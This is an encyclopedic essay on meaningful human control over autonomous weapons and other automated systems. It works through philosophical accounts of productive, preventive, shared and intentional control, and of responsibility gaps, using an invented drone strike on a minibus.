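# Meaningful human control over autonomous systems and the kinds of control philosophers distinguish

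## What meaningful human control is and what control means

Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep enough control, of the right kind, over an autonomous system for its use to be acceptable and for someone to be accountable for what it does. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Writers on ethics and law have since applied it to self-driving cars, surgical robots and automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or largely determines decisions about people, such as whether they get a loan or may enter a country. Many governments and most campaigners accept the demand in general terms, but they disagree about what would satisfy it, partly because the word "control" covers several different relations between a person and a machine.

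A hypothetical case shows the difficulty. An officer orders a strike on military trucks that use a country road. An operator launches a small drone carrying an explosive charge. The drone circles over a stretch of road the officer has marked out, compares its camera images with stored patterns of military vehicles, and dives at the first good match. The operator watches the video on a screen and has an abort button. After forty minutes, a minibus full of civilians comes along. The software classifies it as a truck, a red frame appears around it on the screen, and four seconds later the drone hits it and kills everyone inside.

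The operator was in control in some senses. She started the weapon, could see its camera picture, and had a button that would have stopped it. But she did not choose the minibus or want it hit, and she probably had no time to work out what was inside the red frame. Similar weapons exist. The Israeli Harpy NG can fly over an assigned area for up to nine hours, looking for enemy radar, and attack what it finds with no further human action.

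### Where the phrase comes from

People spoke of human control over weapons for some years before the phrase "meaningful human control" appeared. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, mentions a group of experts who warned in 2010 of a loss of human control over lethal force. It credits the phrase "meaningful human control" to Article 36, a British NGO that works on weapons policy and helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. By then the subject was in the news, and Human Rights Watch (2012) and a Harvard human rights clinic had argued that fully autonomous weapons would be inconsistent with international humanitarian law, the law on how wars may be fought.

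Article 36 was reacting to a gap in British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister assured the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". Two years earlier, though, the Ministry of Defence had written in a doctrine note that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the strength of its own sensors, and that this would be entirely legal if the controlling system applied the legal principles properly. Both statements can be true together if "human control" means only that some person set the limits of the mission. In Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) the organisation rejected that reading and asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack. It listed minimum requirements:

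- The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason why any object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects the weapon will have there.
- A person must start the attack by a positive action.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

The operator on the country road lacks enough information, because she sees a red frame but not why it appeared. It is less clear whether she meets the requirement of positive action. She launched the weapon, but that act started the attack only if the attack began at launch rather than with the dive forty minutes later. Article 36 allowed that one attack may include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful once a system carries out multiple attacks that each need someone to consider the target and its surroundings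 at the time.

The argument is better known as two premises that Richard Moyes of Article 36 and Heather Roff set out for diplomats in 2016 in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding or awareness, does not exercise human control in any substantive sense. Article 36 (2015) had already made the second point more bluntly, telling British members of parliament in a briefing that control has to be more than pressing a button when a computer instructs one to.

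These premises exclude the two extremes and leave everything between them open, including the operator with her screen and her four seconds. Roff and Moyes acknowledged that "meaningful" mainly signals that the concept needs further collective definition. This vagueness has let governments with very different positions discuss the same phrase, and UNIDIR pointed out that humanitarian law already contains undefined terms, such as "unnecessary suffering". But engineers cannot build for a requirement that nobody has specified, and Roff and Moyes conceded that designers had no agreed form of human control to work towards.

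### What the control is for

One way to decide how much control is enough is to ask what it is for. In the ethical and legal arguments about autonomous weapons, the human has three roles.

The human's first role is to act as a fail-safe by catching the machine's errors before they kill people whom the law protects. The argument for this role is that machines err in peculiar ways. In adversarial tests, where researchers search for inputs that fool a system, image classifiers have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A weapon might hit fewer civilians on average than soldiers do and still make mistakes that any soldier would have noticed. A person with a real part in the decision could prevent some of those deaths. How often people in that position catch errors is an empirical question, and the argument fails if they rarely do.

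Human control is also meant to ensure that someone can be held accountable. Convicting someone of a war crime generally requires proof of intent or knowledge. If the aircraft dived at the minibus because of some odd perceptual error, the operator, the officer, the programmers and the manufacturer can each say that they neither intended nor foresaw it, and a court may find nobody to convict. The state could still pay compensation, but unlike a criminal conviction, compensation does not declare the act a wrong and punish a person for it. Defenders of these weapons reply that a conscientious commander releases one only where the conditions for lawful killing hold, and that a commander who releases one elsewhere is to blame for what follows. That seems right, but it assumes that the commander can know what the weapon will meet, and on an open road such knowledge gets worse with every minute the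 weapon circles.

The remaining purpose of human control is to keep decisions about life and death with moral agents, who can understand what it is to kill someone. On this view, even an enemy soldier is entitled not to be killed unless a person has decided that he should die, and no one has decided this when software selects him as a target. Critics answer that an algorithm cannot show disrespect, just as a lion hunting its prey cannot. They may be right, but the people who deployed the algorithm can show disrespect, and the complaint may be about them.

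A person may be there to act as a fail-safe, to be accountable, or to decide on each death, and could do one of these jobs but fail at the others. Someone acting as a fail-safe needs time, a clear picture of the situation and a working abort button. An accountable person needs the knowledge and role that make it fair to blame her, and she may have finished her part before the launch. If a human is supposed to decide on each death, the fact that nobody pressed the abort button is weak evidence that anyone made that decision.

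### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe the operator's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system finds, selects and attacks a target. A person is *in the loop* if she must approve each action before the system takes it. She is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while she watches and can stop it. When people are *out of the loop*, no one can intervene after the system is activated.

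The operator on the country road was on the loop. She would have been in the loop if the red frame had come up with a request for permission and the aircraft had kept circling until she answered. She would have been out of the loop if the radio link had failed after launch. Armed forces already use supervised, on-the-loop systems with little controversy, chiefly to shoot down incoming missiles and shells, as Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun do. Those systems work so fast that they leave little time for approval, and they target objects rather than people.

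These terms specify the point at which a person could intervene, but not how good the intervention would be. An operator in the loop who approves every red frame within a second is the button-presser of Article 36's second premise. An operator on the loop with four seconds to act may be hardly better placed than one with no radio link at all. Conversely, a commander might identify a particular column of tanks and fire a salvo of missiles that divide the tanks among themselves. Nobody can call the missiles back, yet most people would say that a human chose those targets. UNIDIR saw an advantage in the phrase "meaningful human control" because it draws attention to the quality of control, which the somewhat ambiguous term "loop" does not.

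### Three ambiguous words

The word *meaningful* in this phrase can be read in three ways. It can describe the human, meaning that control should lie with a person who is fit to exercise it, which rules out putting a layperson in charge of software that reads X-rays. More often it describes the control, which must be real rather than nominal. A driver whose car suddenly hands back the steering needs 8 to 15 seconds on average to regain awareness of the situation, so her control during those seconds is nominal. Control can also be nominal when the person doesn't know the reasons for a system's output. When an algorithm flagged the architect Eyal Weizman as a security risk and he lost his permission to enter the United States without a visa, the official who dealt with him could not tell him why, and wanted fifteen years of his travel history in order to find out. On the third reading, people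 should keep control over whatever is meaningful in life. Software that decides which films get made, or what a good job candidate is like, could undermine that control even if it never made a technical error.

The word "human" in "meaningful human control" doesn't specify which human. The designers of a system control much that its operator cannot. One set of images used to train software to detect skin cancer held 2,436 pictures with a recorded skin colour, of which only 10 showed darker skin, and no doctor using the finished product could correct that. Governments control where people may use a system. Discussions of control tend to forget the people whom a system affects. A cyclist can look a driver in the eye to make sure that he has noticed her, but she loses that small piece of control when software drives. The passengers in the minibus had no control of any kind, though they might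 have taken another road had they known what the aircraft was looking for. "Human" can also describe a style of control, so that a machine would count as being under human control if its behaviour responded to human moral reasons, even with nobody at a screen.

*Control* has to be control over something. UNIDIR asked whether people meant control over the weapon system, over its critical functions such as selecting and attacking targets, or over individual attacks. It noticed that many who had borrowed the phrase from Article 36 had dropped the words "over individual attacks". Control can also be over the data that trained the system, the inputs it receives and the places where people use it. The operator had almost no control over the strike on the minibus, but the officer who chose a road with civilian traffic had plenty of control over whether such a mistake could happen.

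### What it is to control something

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed in 1984 that A controls B if and only if A can bring B into whichever of its normal states A wants. *What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean?*, a card from a training tool for AI projects in the British Ministry of Defence, uses this definition and draws two conditions from it. The controller must have intentions about what the thing should do, and must be able to make it do that.

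Under Dennett's definition, a driver controls a car's front wheels because she can put them at whichever angle she likes within their normal range. The circling aircraft is a harder case because one first has to say what its normal states are. On a coarse list, it can sit on its launcher, circle over one stretch of road or another, or break off after an abort command. The operator can bring about any of these, so on that list she controls it. A finer list includes diving at a particular truck or a particular minibus, which are also normal states because the weapon is built to dive at vehicles. The operator cannot choose among these dives and can only block one when it comes up. By this definition, she therefore controls whether the weapon flies and roughly where, but not whom it hits.

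To be useful for autonomous weapons, the definition needs a list that includes the states that matter morally, and it does not identify those states. Someone could defend the coarse list by saying that the machine should choose the vehicle. But that reasoning removes every choice left to the machine from the list of things the person has to control, so she would count as fully in control of a weapon that decided nearly everything.

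Dennett's account does help with a difficult case in the debate. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and processors, and computers then guide the missile. The contributor to Just Security who raised this example held that the pilot still has meaningful human control, and warned against definitions that would rule out weapons long in use. On Dennett's account, the pilot has control because he can send the missile at whichever aircraft on the display he wants. The operator had no such choice of vehicle. The two cases therefore differ in what the person could choose rather than in dependence on machines, although the pilot's choice still depends on the display being accurate.

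Control also differs from causation. Dennett (2019) illustrated the difference with remote control and ballistic trajectories. Whoever fires a shell causes it to land where it does but cannot steer it in flight. Even causing exactly what one wants may fall short of control. Suppose an operator wants to launch so badly that her hands shake, and one of them accidentally knocks the launch switch. Her wish caused the launch, but she did not control it. Responsibility does not closely match either causation or control. The Ministry of Defence card gives the example of someone who throws a stone at a window and runs off before it lands. He is responsible for the broken glass if he could easily have predicted it.

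Control also depends on knowledge. The card takes from Deane Baker's book *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022) the point that a person who does not know about a device's unlabelled off switch does not control the device, while someone who knows about the switch may. The card describes an intermediate case as "bare control", illustrated by an unmarked dial that turns a thing left or right without letting the user set how far. An abort button beside an unexplained red frame gives an operator little more control than that dial, because she knows what the button does but has little idea when she ought to press it.

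### Four kinds of control

Dennett's single definition runs together several things that come apart on the country road.

*Productive control* is the power to bring about an intended result. The operator had it over the launch and the search area, but not over the result that mattered, destroying a military truck, because the weapon could just as easily destroy a minibus.

*Preventive control* is the power to stop or block a result, whether or not one uses it. The abort button nominally gave her this power, but she actually had it only if four seconds were enough to recognize the minibus and press the button.

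*Shared control* is control of one process divided among several people, or between people and machines. The officer drew the search area, the operator launched and watched, and the software matched the pattern and timed the dive. Machines can share control because control in the engineer's sense does not require a mind. A thermostat controls a room's temperature by measuring and correcting it.

A person has *control in the intentional order* when a system does what that person intends, plans or has reason to want, even without moment-by-moment intervention. The strike on the minibus was a failure of this control because the officer's plan was to destroy trucks. If the aircraft had reliably hit trucks and nothing else, the officer could have had this kind of control while the operator slept.

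The four labels cover distinctions drawn in separate literatures. Military writers contrast positive with negative control, robotics researchers study how people and machines share a task, and philosophers of action ask what connects an intention with the action that fulfils it. Since nobody designed the labels as a set, they may well overlap. For example, if the operator had pressed abort in time, she would have both blocked a strike and brought about the result she intended.

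## Productive control, or getting a system to do what one intends

If a truck had come along the country road instead of the minibus, the drone would have hit what the officer wanted without the operator doing anything differently. One hit or one miss is therefore weak evidence about productive control. Knowing how often the intended result would follow if the traffic or the light were slightly different is more useful. Dennett's definition does not specify how reliably a controller must be able to bring about the state she wants.

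### Control as a success rate

In *The contours of control*, the philosopher Joshua Shepherd (2013) makes reliability the measure of control. He holds that the content of an agent's intention is a plan, which covers the result she wants and how she means to achieve it. A basketball player's plan might be to face the basket, find the rim, aim just beyond its front edge, follow through and score. She succeeds to the extent that what happens matches the plan. If she planned for the ball to drop in without touching the rim and it bounces in off the rim, the match is close but imperfect.

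An outcome can also match an intention by pure luck. Shepherd imagines Frankie, a dreadful batter who thinks self-belief is all he needs. Frankie shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run. His intention caused just what he intended, but he would probably have missed if the pitch had been an inch higher or slightly faster. To separate skill from luck, Shepherd defines an agent's degree of control as her success rate when she tries to carry out the same intention across a large and well-selected set of circumstances.

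The rate depends on how close a match counts as success. In another of Shepherd's examples, Bill throws a dart at the bullseye a hundred times. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. His control is therefore 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on the standard. Shepherd doubts that talk of Bill's total control refers to anything precise.

An agent's degree of control also depends on the circumstances in the set. An amateur may throw well in his own pub with his own darts and badly elsewhere, while a professional throws well almost anywhere. Shepherd calls a set well selected if it gives an interesting measure of control, which leaves much of the choice to whoever is measuring. He also requires the set to be large enough for robust statistics and to hold the agent's causal powers fixed in some principled way, since tools increase those powers and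 injuries reduce them. He allows tools to count as part of the agent's physical make-up, so the account can cover a person who acts through a weapon.

### Why a fluke is not control

Suppose an operator intends to launch, and the intention makes her hand tremble so much that it knocks the launch switch. She gets what she wants without controlling it. Philosophers call this deviant causation, in which an intention causes the intended result but in the wrong way. The deviation can also occur after the action has begun. In a case from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise frightens a herd of pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The gunman wanted the death and caused it, but he did not kill his enemy intentionally.

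The right way is hard to define without calling it "a controlled way", which would make a definition of control circular. Shepherd avoids this by appealing to the agent's success rate. An agent exercises control when her result is within the range she normally achieves and comes about in a way that normally produces her successes. The gunman fails this test because someone who relied on missing and frightening pigs would almost never kill anyone.

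A player who makes half of his free throws may make one and miss the next, with no relevant difference in how he threw. Shepherd attributes the different outcomes to noise and holds that, by this test, the player exercised as much control in the miss as in the hit. By the same reasoning, an officer whose munition hits a truck deserves no more credit than if noise had made it miss.

A system can pass the test by a strange route if that route is reliable. Suppose a drone's software has learned to recognize military trucks by the dust they raise. In the desert it finds trucks this way nearly every time, so its successes there are not flukes. On a paved street it would miss trucks, and in the fields outside a town it might dive at a tractor. Testers would discover this only if they tested it in such places.

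Reliability alone does not show who is in control, either. Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, allows that systems which are not agents can have control too, so a weapon could hit trucks reliably for reasons that have nothing to do with a particular person who wants them hit. Mikayla Kelley, in *A Control Theory of Action*, sets three conditions for controlling a movement, whether it is one's own or that of another person or thing:

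- **Aim.** While the movement happens, the controller represents it as something to bring about. She need not do so consciously.
- **Modal.** The success is no accident. It would have come about in slightly different circumstances too, or the movement would have changed to match if the controller had aimed at something slightly different.
- **Explanatory.** The controller's aim is part of the reason for the success, and the rest of the explanation lies mostly in her own body and mind or in things she uses as means.

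Kelley illustrates the explanatory condition with a patient who intends to kick his leg and a mind-reading doctor who obliges by tapping his knee with a hammer. The doctor is skilled enough that the leg would kick despite various obstacles, and the patient's intention helps to explain the kick. Even so, the doctor controls the kick, not the patient. The patient would control it if he knew about the doctor and intended to kick by means of the tap. Similarly, a farmer beside the country road who hates the trucks may get his wish whenever the drone dives, but only the people who sent the drone use it as a means to that end.

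The modal condition also captures whether a system responds to changes in what its user intends. Shepherd's measure misses this because it holds the intention fixed. A munition may be robust, hitting trucks in almost any weather, yet give the officer no way to make it spare fuel tankers or attack radar sets instead.

In another of Davidson's cases, a climber intends to drop his partner, and the intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and his partner falls. Shepherd and Kelley disagree about whether the climber exercises any control. On Shepherd's account he does not, because the trembling is a deviant route from the intention to the drop. Kelley grants him a small degree of control, since he would have lost his nerve and dropped his partner in a range of similar situations, but she agrees that this is not the kind of control intentional action requires.

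### A munition in the desert and near a town

An invented example shows how much the choice of circumstances matters. A munition that selects its own targets hits the intended kind of target, military trucks, in 95 of 100 runs in open desert, but in only 60 of 100 near a town, where there is more traffic and clutter. If 80% of its uses are in the desert and the rest are near a town, its overall rate is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88 in 100. If a commander confines it to the desert, the rate rises to 95 in 100 with the same software and no closer supervision.

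In a hundred uses at the original mix of locations, the munition would fail about 12 times, and 8 of those failures would happen near the town, which accounts for only a fifth of the uses. Limits set in advance, such as a ban on use near the town, can therefore prevent some of the failures that people usually expect supervision to prevent.

A manufacturer could also reach 95 by leaving the town runs out of its test report. That changes neither the weapon nor its use, so an officer who launches it near a town still gets 60. The overall figure of 88 would mislead him too, because it averages over two kinds of place and he is in only one. The sensible set for judging his control contains the circumstances he could not rule out when he launched. If a convoy might reach the outskirts of the town before the munition strikes, the outskirts belong in the set, even if he hopes to hit the convoy in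 the open.

Several groups have a say in which circumstances count. Engineers and testers choose the trial conditions, and commanders choose where and when to launch. The enemy also has some choice, and has reason to drive its trucks into the town once it learns how the munition performs there. The town's residents have the strongest interest in the town runs but usually have no say. *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) calls for exercises, trials and experience in the theatre of war, so that people have grounds for confidence that a system can identify legitimate targets. Such experience can correct for a test range that was too easy, but armed forces acquire some of it only by using the weapon where mistakes kill people.

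Someone also has to choose what counts as success. If the goal is to hit a truck, a munition that lands in sand and one that hits a minibus both count as failures, and a success rate of 60 in 100 does not distinguish them. Adding "and harms no civilian" to the goal could lower the rate, because some of the runs that hit a truck may also have killed civilians nearby.

### Whether commanders control what autonomous weapons do

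Even a commander who knows these rates does not choose the particular truck. Some philosophers conclude that he has no control over whom the weapon kills, and so is not responsible for those deaths. In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, directed by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. He argues that the more autonomous such machines are, the less it seems right to hold responsible the people who design them or order them into action. Because he also thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

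The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, reconstructs the argument with a drone that mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if he had control over it.
2. The commander ordered a patrol, but the drone selected the target, so he had no control over whether these soldiers were bombed.
3. He is therefore not responsible for the bombing.
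4. The drone is not responsible either, because it is not a moral agent.
5. If there are no other candidates, nobody is responsible, although a human pilot who had bombed the same soldiers normally would be.

The result is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one seems to be properly responsible.

Himmelreich replies that the commander does control something, and that this is enough to meet the requirement of control. On his definition, a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if he can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if he gave the order and would not occur if he didn't. A commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time controls whether the compound is bombed. If he orders it to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, he does not control whether it bombs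 a particular one, since in similar situations it might have attacked another target or none. But he does control the wider outcome that the weapon is on patrol and bombs either some target or none. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome and holds that the commander is answerable for taking the risk it involves.

Himmelreich supports this with the example of a killer who has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which victim dies, but no one would excuse him for that reason. Because the killer has bad intentions and most commanders do not, Himmelreich adds the example of a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers after an injured climber, knowing the risk. The climber and a ranger die. The commander may have done nothing wrong, but people can fairly ask her to justify the decision.

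The reply succeeds against the claim that commanders control nothing that matters, but it is less clear that it closes the responsibility gap. Once the weapon is flying, it will certainly either bomb some target or bomb none, so controlling that outcome amounts to little more than controlling whether to deploy the weapon. Sparrow can accept that the commander has this control. He wants someone to answer for the deaths themselves, and thinks the relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. The commander can tell them why he ordered the patrol, but not why the drone targeted these men, except that it made a mistake. Himmelreich accepts this limit and says that the commander is not responsible for the bombing as such. Other philosophers would hold the commander responsible for it because it traces back to a decision he did control.

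Himmelreich's definition also does not measure productive control. It sets no condition on what the commander intended, so he can control an outcome that is the opposite of what he ordered. Control under this definition is also all or nothing. The invented munition fails in 5 of 100 desert runs, so strictly its commander does not control whether it hits a truck, unless the failures happen in situations that are not "relevantly similar". Himmelreich sets aside the question of which situations are similar enough, which is much the same as the question of which runs to count. Shepherd's measure would give the commander a control of 0.95 over hitting a truck, which seems a better description of his position, so a commander can fully control the risk but control the result only to a degree.

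### A weapon that keeps learning

Sparrow was partly worried about machines that learn from experience, because their actions soon become somewhat unpredictable. Suppose the invented weapon is a reusable drone whose software updates how it identifies military vehicles after every flight. It passed its desert trials with a score of 95 in 100. For two months the enemy carries ammunition in white vans, so the software comes to treat white vans as targets, and the drone then destroys a baker's white van.

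Shepherd's method requires testers to hold the agent's causal powers fixed, but this weapon changes between flights, so the figure of 95 belongs to a version of the software that the army no longer flies. Testers could put many copies of the drone through many possible histories and count the successes, but they would have to guess what the enemy will do.

Himmelreich's reply still applies, since the drone would not have attacked anything if the commander had kept it on the ground. But it applies only because "some target or no target" covers whatever the software might learn. He does not say how improbable a particular result can be and still belong to the outcome a commander controls, which matters in cases like the baker's van.

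The commander's responsibility then depends heavily on what he could foresee. Himmelreich argues that mistakes are foreseeable, because neither people nor machines distinguish targets perfectly, and that armed forces will test their weapons and tell commanders how likely a malfunction is. But if a weapon keeps learning, the test result goes out of date. The commander knows that the drone may make mistakes, but not how many or that they will involve vans. It still seems fair to blame him if he knew this and sent the drone anyway. If his superiors assured him that the tested malfunction rate still held, more of the blame belongs to them. An army could avoid the problem by freezing the software after the trials and repeating them before releasing an update, though the drone would then adapt more slowly.

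### Control without power over a thing

Sparrow and Himmelreich argue about what a commander can make a weapon do. In the preprint *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that control is better understood as the ability to set goals one can plausibly attain and then attain them reliably, without reference to power over a thing. The goals cannot be things that would happen anyway, so humanity does not control the sunrise, and success must be more reliable than chance. In the debate they are responding to, losing control usually means that people can no longer constrain an AI system. They care more about whether people can still get what they want, and give the example of a farmer who cannot cook and so goes hungry after a great harvest.

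Chin and colleagues' definition changes who counts as being in control in the country road example. Suppose the officer's goal is to keep supplies from reaching the front. If the drone hits only trucks but the supplies go by rail, he has power over the drone but no control over whether the supplies arrive. If engineers reliably close the road and the railway whenever he asks, he is in control without having power over any weapon. Chin and colleagues also count the ability to change one's goals as part of control. An officer who hears of a ceasefire while the drone is out of radio contact has lost that ability, even if the drone does what he intended when he launched it. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it, for example if AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts.

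The definition has a serious weakness when applied to weapons, because Chin and colleagues let what counts as reliable depend on the context and on whoever sets the goal. An army that wants a road closed, and does not count dead civilians as failures, could be in control by its own standard even if its drones hit one minibus for every nine trucks. The passengers have lost control under the same definition, since control is always relative to someone's goals. But a court trying the officer would still have to determine how much power he had to make the drone hit a truck.

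## Preventive control, or being able to stop a system

For most of its flight, the drone over the country road did what everybody wanted, and the operator left it alone. Whether she was controlling it during that time depends on what it takes to control something without acting on it. In 1978 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill. Gravity moves the car, and the driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he may never steer or brake on the way down. Frankfurt held that the car still moves under the driver's guidance, because he is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and in a position to do so more or less effectively.

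Frankfurt tried to explain what makes a bodily movement an action by looking at the person's relation to the movement while it is going on. The standard view, which goes back to Davidson, looks instead at whether the right beliefs, desires or intentions caused the movement. On Frankfurt's view, someone carrying a full cup across a room guides it all the way, even when nothing threatens to spill it, because her hand would correct the cup if it tipped. Ezio Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, defends this view and adds a reason why control must have a passive form. If controlling always meant doing something, explaining action by control would be circular.

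Alfred Mele objected that the driver can't be satisfied with the car's course unless he wants something from it, and that normally he wouldn't have coasted if he hadn't wanted to. The coasting would then have a mental cause. Di Nucci replied that the driver may want only to get home. Coasting doesn't interfere with that, so he lets it continue without forming an intention to coast. The same may be true of an operator who wants the mission to go well and has no view about the particular truck the drone is diving at.

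Frankfurt's two conditions can fail separately. A driver who has fallen asleep isn't prepared to intervene, and one whose brakes have failed isn't in a position to. While the drone circled, the operator met both conditions for the flight as a whole, since she could have ended it at any time. She may not have met the second condition during the final dive, when she had four seconds to intervene. Frankfurt's phrase "more or less effectively" doesn't specify how effectively a person must be able to intervene.

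### The learner and the driving instructor

John Martin Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, uses a driving-school car with dual controls to separate two kinds of control, a distinction he developed further with Mark Ravizza. The learner turns right because she means to. The instructor never touches his controls, but he would have made the car turn right anyway if she had shown any inclination to go elsewhere. The learner has *guidance control* because she actually steers the car and does so from her own capacity to respond to reasons. She lacks *regulative control*, the power to make the car go another way. Drivers normally have both, so the difference is easy to miss.

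Fischer holds that moral responsibility requires only guidance control. If the learner deliberately drives into a neighbour's hedge on the right, the fact that the instructor would have steered the car there anyway doesn't excuse her, because she didn't know it and it played no part in what she did.

Frankfurt and Fischer both speak of guidance but set different conditions for it. Frankfurt's coasting driver must be able to intervene to count as guiding the car, whereas Fischer's learner can guide it without being able to change its course. Di Nucci's *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* considers another of Frankfurt's cases, in which Black stands ready to manipulate Jones's brain if Jones doesn't kill Smith on his own. Jones kills Smith unprompted and Black does nothing. Di Nucci suggests that Black still takes part by Frankfurt's own standard of guidance, because he can step in and correct or inhibit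 what Jones does. By the same reasoning, an attentive instructor takes part in the whole drive, and an operator with a working abort button takes part in the strikes she allows as well as those she stops.

Guidance control over a launch may be enough for someone whose role is to be accountable for it, even if a superior would have launched the missile anyway. Someone who serves as a fail-safe needs regulative control, because they can protect people only if their decision can change what the weapon hits.

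### Active, virtual and reserve control

An instructor who never touches the controls may be watching every junction or looking out of the side window. The political philosopher Philip Pettit's terms help to separate these cases. Control is *active* when the controller intervenes to direct what happens. It is *virtual* when things go as she wants without her help, but she would step in if they didn't. It is *reserve* when she isn't following events with any particular result in mind, but could step in if she came to want to. The operator watching the drone's video has virtual control, provided that she would abort a bad dive and has time to do so. A headquarters that can recall the drone but isn't following its flight has reserve control.

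Pettit (2009) gives the example of a rider who lets the reins go slack. The horse may run wherever it likes, yet it remains under the rider's control because the rider can pull on the reins. Pettit uses the example in a discussion of political freedom to argue that people aren't free merely because nobody interferes with them. Pettit (2024) applies a similar idea to democracy, where citizens may control their government's conduct "on an active or standby basis" and so needn't take every decision themselves.

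Because the rider can pull the reins, the horse runs at his discretion. To keep it out of a ditch, though, he has to see the ditch and pull in time, which is more likely if he has been watching the ground. Reserve control over a weapon has the same weakness, since a headquarters can't correct an error until somebody reports it. Such control may still be useful over a long campaign, when an army has days to withdraw a weapon that keeps hitting the wrong targets.

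### Is an unused veto exercised or only possessed?

Suppose the drone dives at a real truck and the operator, who could stop it, lets it strike. One could say that she exercised control by allowing the strike, or that she had control but didn't use it.

In *Negative Agency*, Randolph Clarke discusses a woman who decides not to take a chocolate. Gravity keeps her arms at her sides, and the chocolates stay in their box. She could move the chocolates, so their position is under her control, but she isn't controlling it. Clarke thinks the same may be true of her arms. On this reasoning, an operator who doesn't use a veto would have control without exercising it, just as the woman does with the chocolates.

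However, people refrain for reasons, sometimes with difficulty, and others praise them for it. Clarke says that if he deserves credit for refraining from smoking for twenty years, he deserves it for the whole period, including the hours when he was asleep. A street mime who stands frozen for many minutes is working hard at not moving, and Clarke accepts that her refraining is her act of holding the pose. Similarly, the operator may have made an effort. She may have noticed a cyclist behind the truck, moved her finger to the button, seen the cyclist turn off the road, and let the dive go ahead. It seems wrong to describe her in the same terms as someone who had left to make coffee and was not watching.

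The usual defense of such credit, which is to find some action that the omission consists in, often fails. Clarke imagines a doctor who is dining in a restaurant when she should be giving a patient a life-saving injection. The patient dies because she didn't give it, but her dining didn't cause his death, and he would also have died if she had been dancing. Fischer and Ravizza held that simple omissions consist in how the person actually moves or keeps still at the time. Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, objects that a man who fails to raise his arm may be waving it at his side, first fast and then slowly, but his failure to raise it doesn't slow down.

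Clarke's objections count against treating every omission as a hidden action, but they leave room for exercising control without one. In *Negative Agency* he allows that a person who refrains exercises her capacity to do things intentionally, even if there is nothing that is her act of refraining. He gives a set of conditions that together are sufficient:

- She is able to do the thing, has the opportunity, and believes that she can do it.
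- She intends not to do it, and this intention prevents her from doing it without taking away her control over whether she does.
- She is aware that she isn't doing it.

The operator who watched the cyclist meets these conditions. Another operator might have a full minute to abort a strike on a minibus and spend it reading a message. This would be an unwitting omission, because she could and should have acted but wasn't aware that she was failing to. The original operator, who had only four seconds, may have had no real opportunity to act. The flight record alone wouldn't distinguish the three cases, because none would include an abort command.

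A person who doesn't use her veto therefore still exercises control if she is judging the case and would have used the veto had the case looked different. If she isn't paying attention, she has control but doesn't exercise it, and if she couldn't have acted in time, she doesn't have control. Some philosophers might prefer to keep the word "exercise" for interventions, but they would need another way to distinguish the operator who watched the cyclist from the one who read her message, because the difference affects what each has to answer for.

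What people with a veto are responsible for also depends on whether the veto would have worked. In an example that Fischer and Clarke both discuss, John sees a child drowning and can't be bothered to help. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Both philosophers hold him responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for failing to save it. They judge differently if there are no sharks, but someone monitoring John's thoughts would have stopped him from deciding to help. The monitor never has to act, and John could have saved the child if he had decided to. They think he can then be responsible for not saving the child, even though he could not have saved it with the monitor there.

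Fischer explains the difference by whether the result depended on how John moved his body, leaving aside interference that never occurred. An operator who ignores a minibus while her radio link is dead is like John in the shark case. She is to blame for not trying to stop the strike, but pressing the button would not have stopped it.

### Four links in a successful stop

When a weapon is about to hit the wrong target, its supervisor prevents the strike only if four things happen. She must notice the dive, judge correctly that it should stop, and act in time, and then the stop must work. Suppose the chance of noticing is 0.9. Once she has noticed, the chance of judging correctly is 0.8. Given a correct judgement, the chance of acting in time is 0.7, and if she does act, the stop works with a chance of 0.99. These figures are invented. Multiplied together, they give the chance of a successful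 stop:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.99 ≈ 0.50

In a hundred such emergencies, she would fail to notice 10, misjudge 18 and act too late in about 22. She would use the stop in time in the other 50 or so, and the stop itself would fail about once in two hundred emergencies. About half of the mistaken strikes would still go ahead, even though a manufacturer could truthfully advertise a stop that works 99 times in 100.

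A stop button supplies the last link and helps a person act in time, because pressing a large button within reach is faster than searching through a menu. It doesn't help with noticing or judging. Replacing this button with a perfect one would raise the overall chance from 0.499 to 0.504. Giving the person enough more time to increase her chance of acting in time from 0.7 to 0.9 would raise the overall chance to about 0.64.

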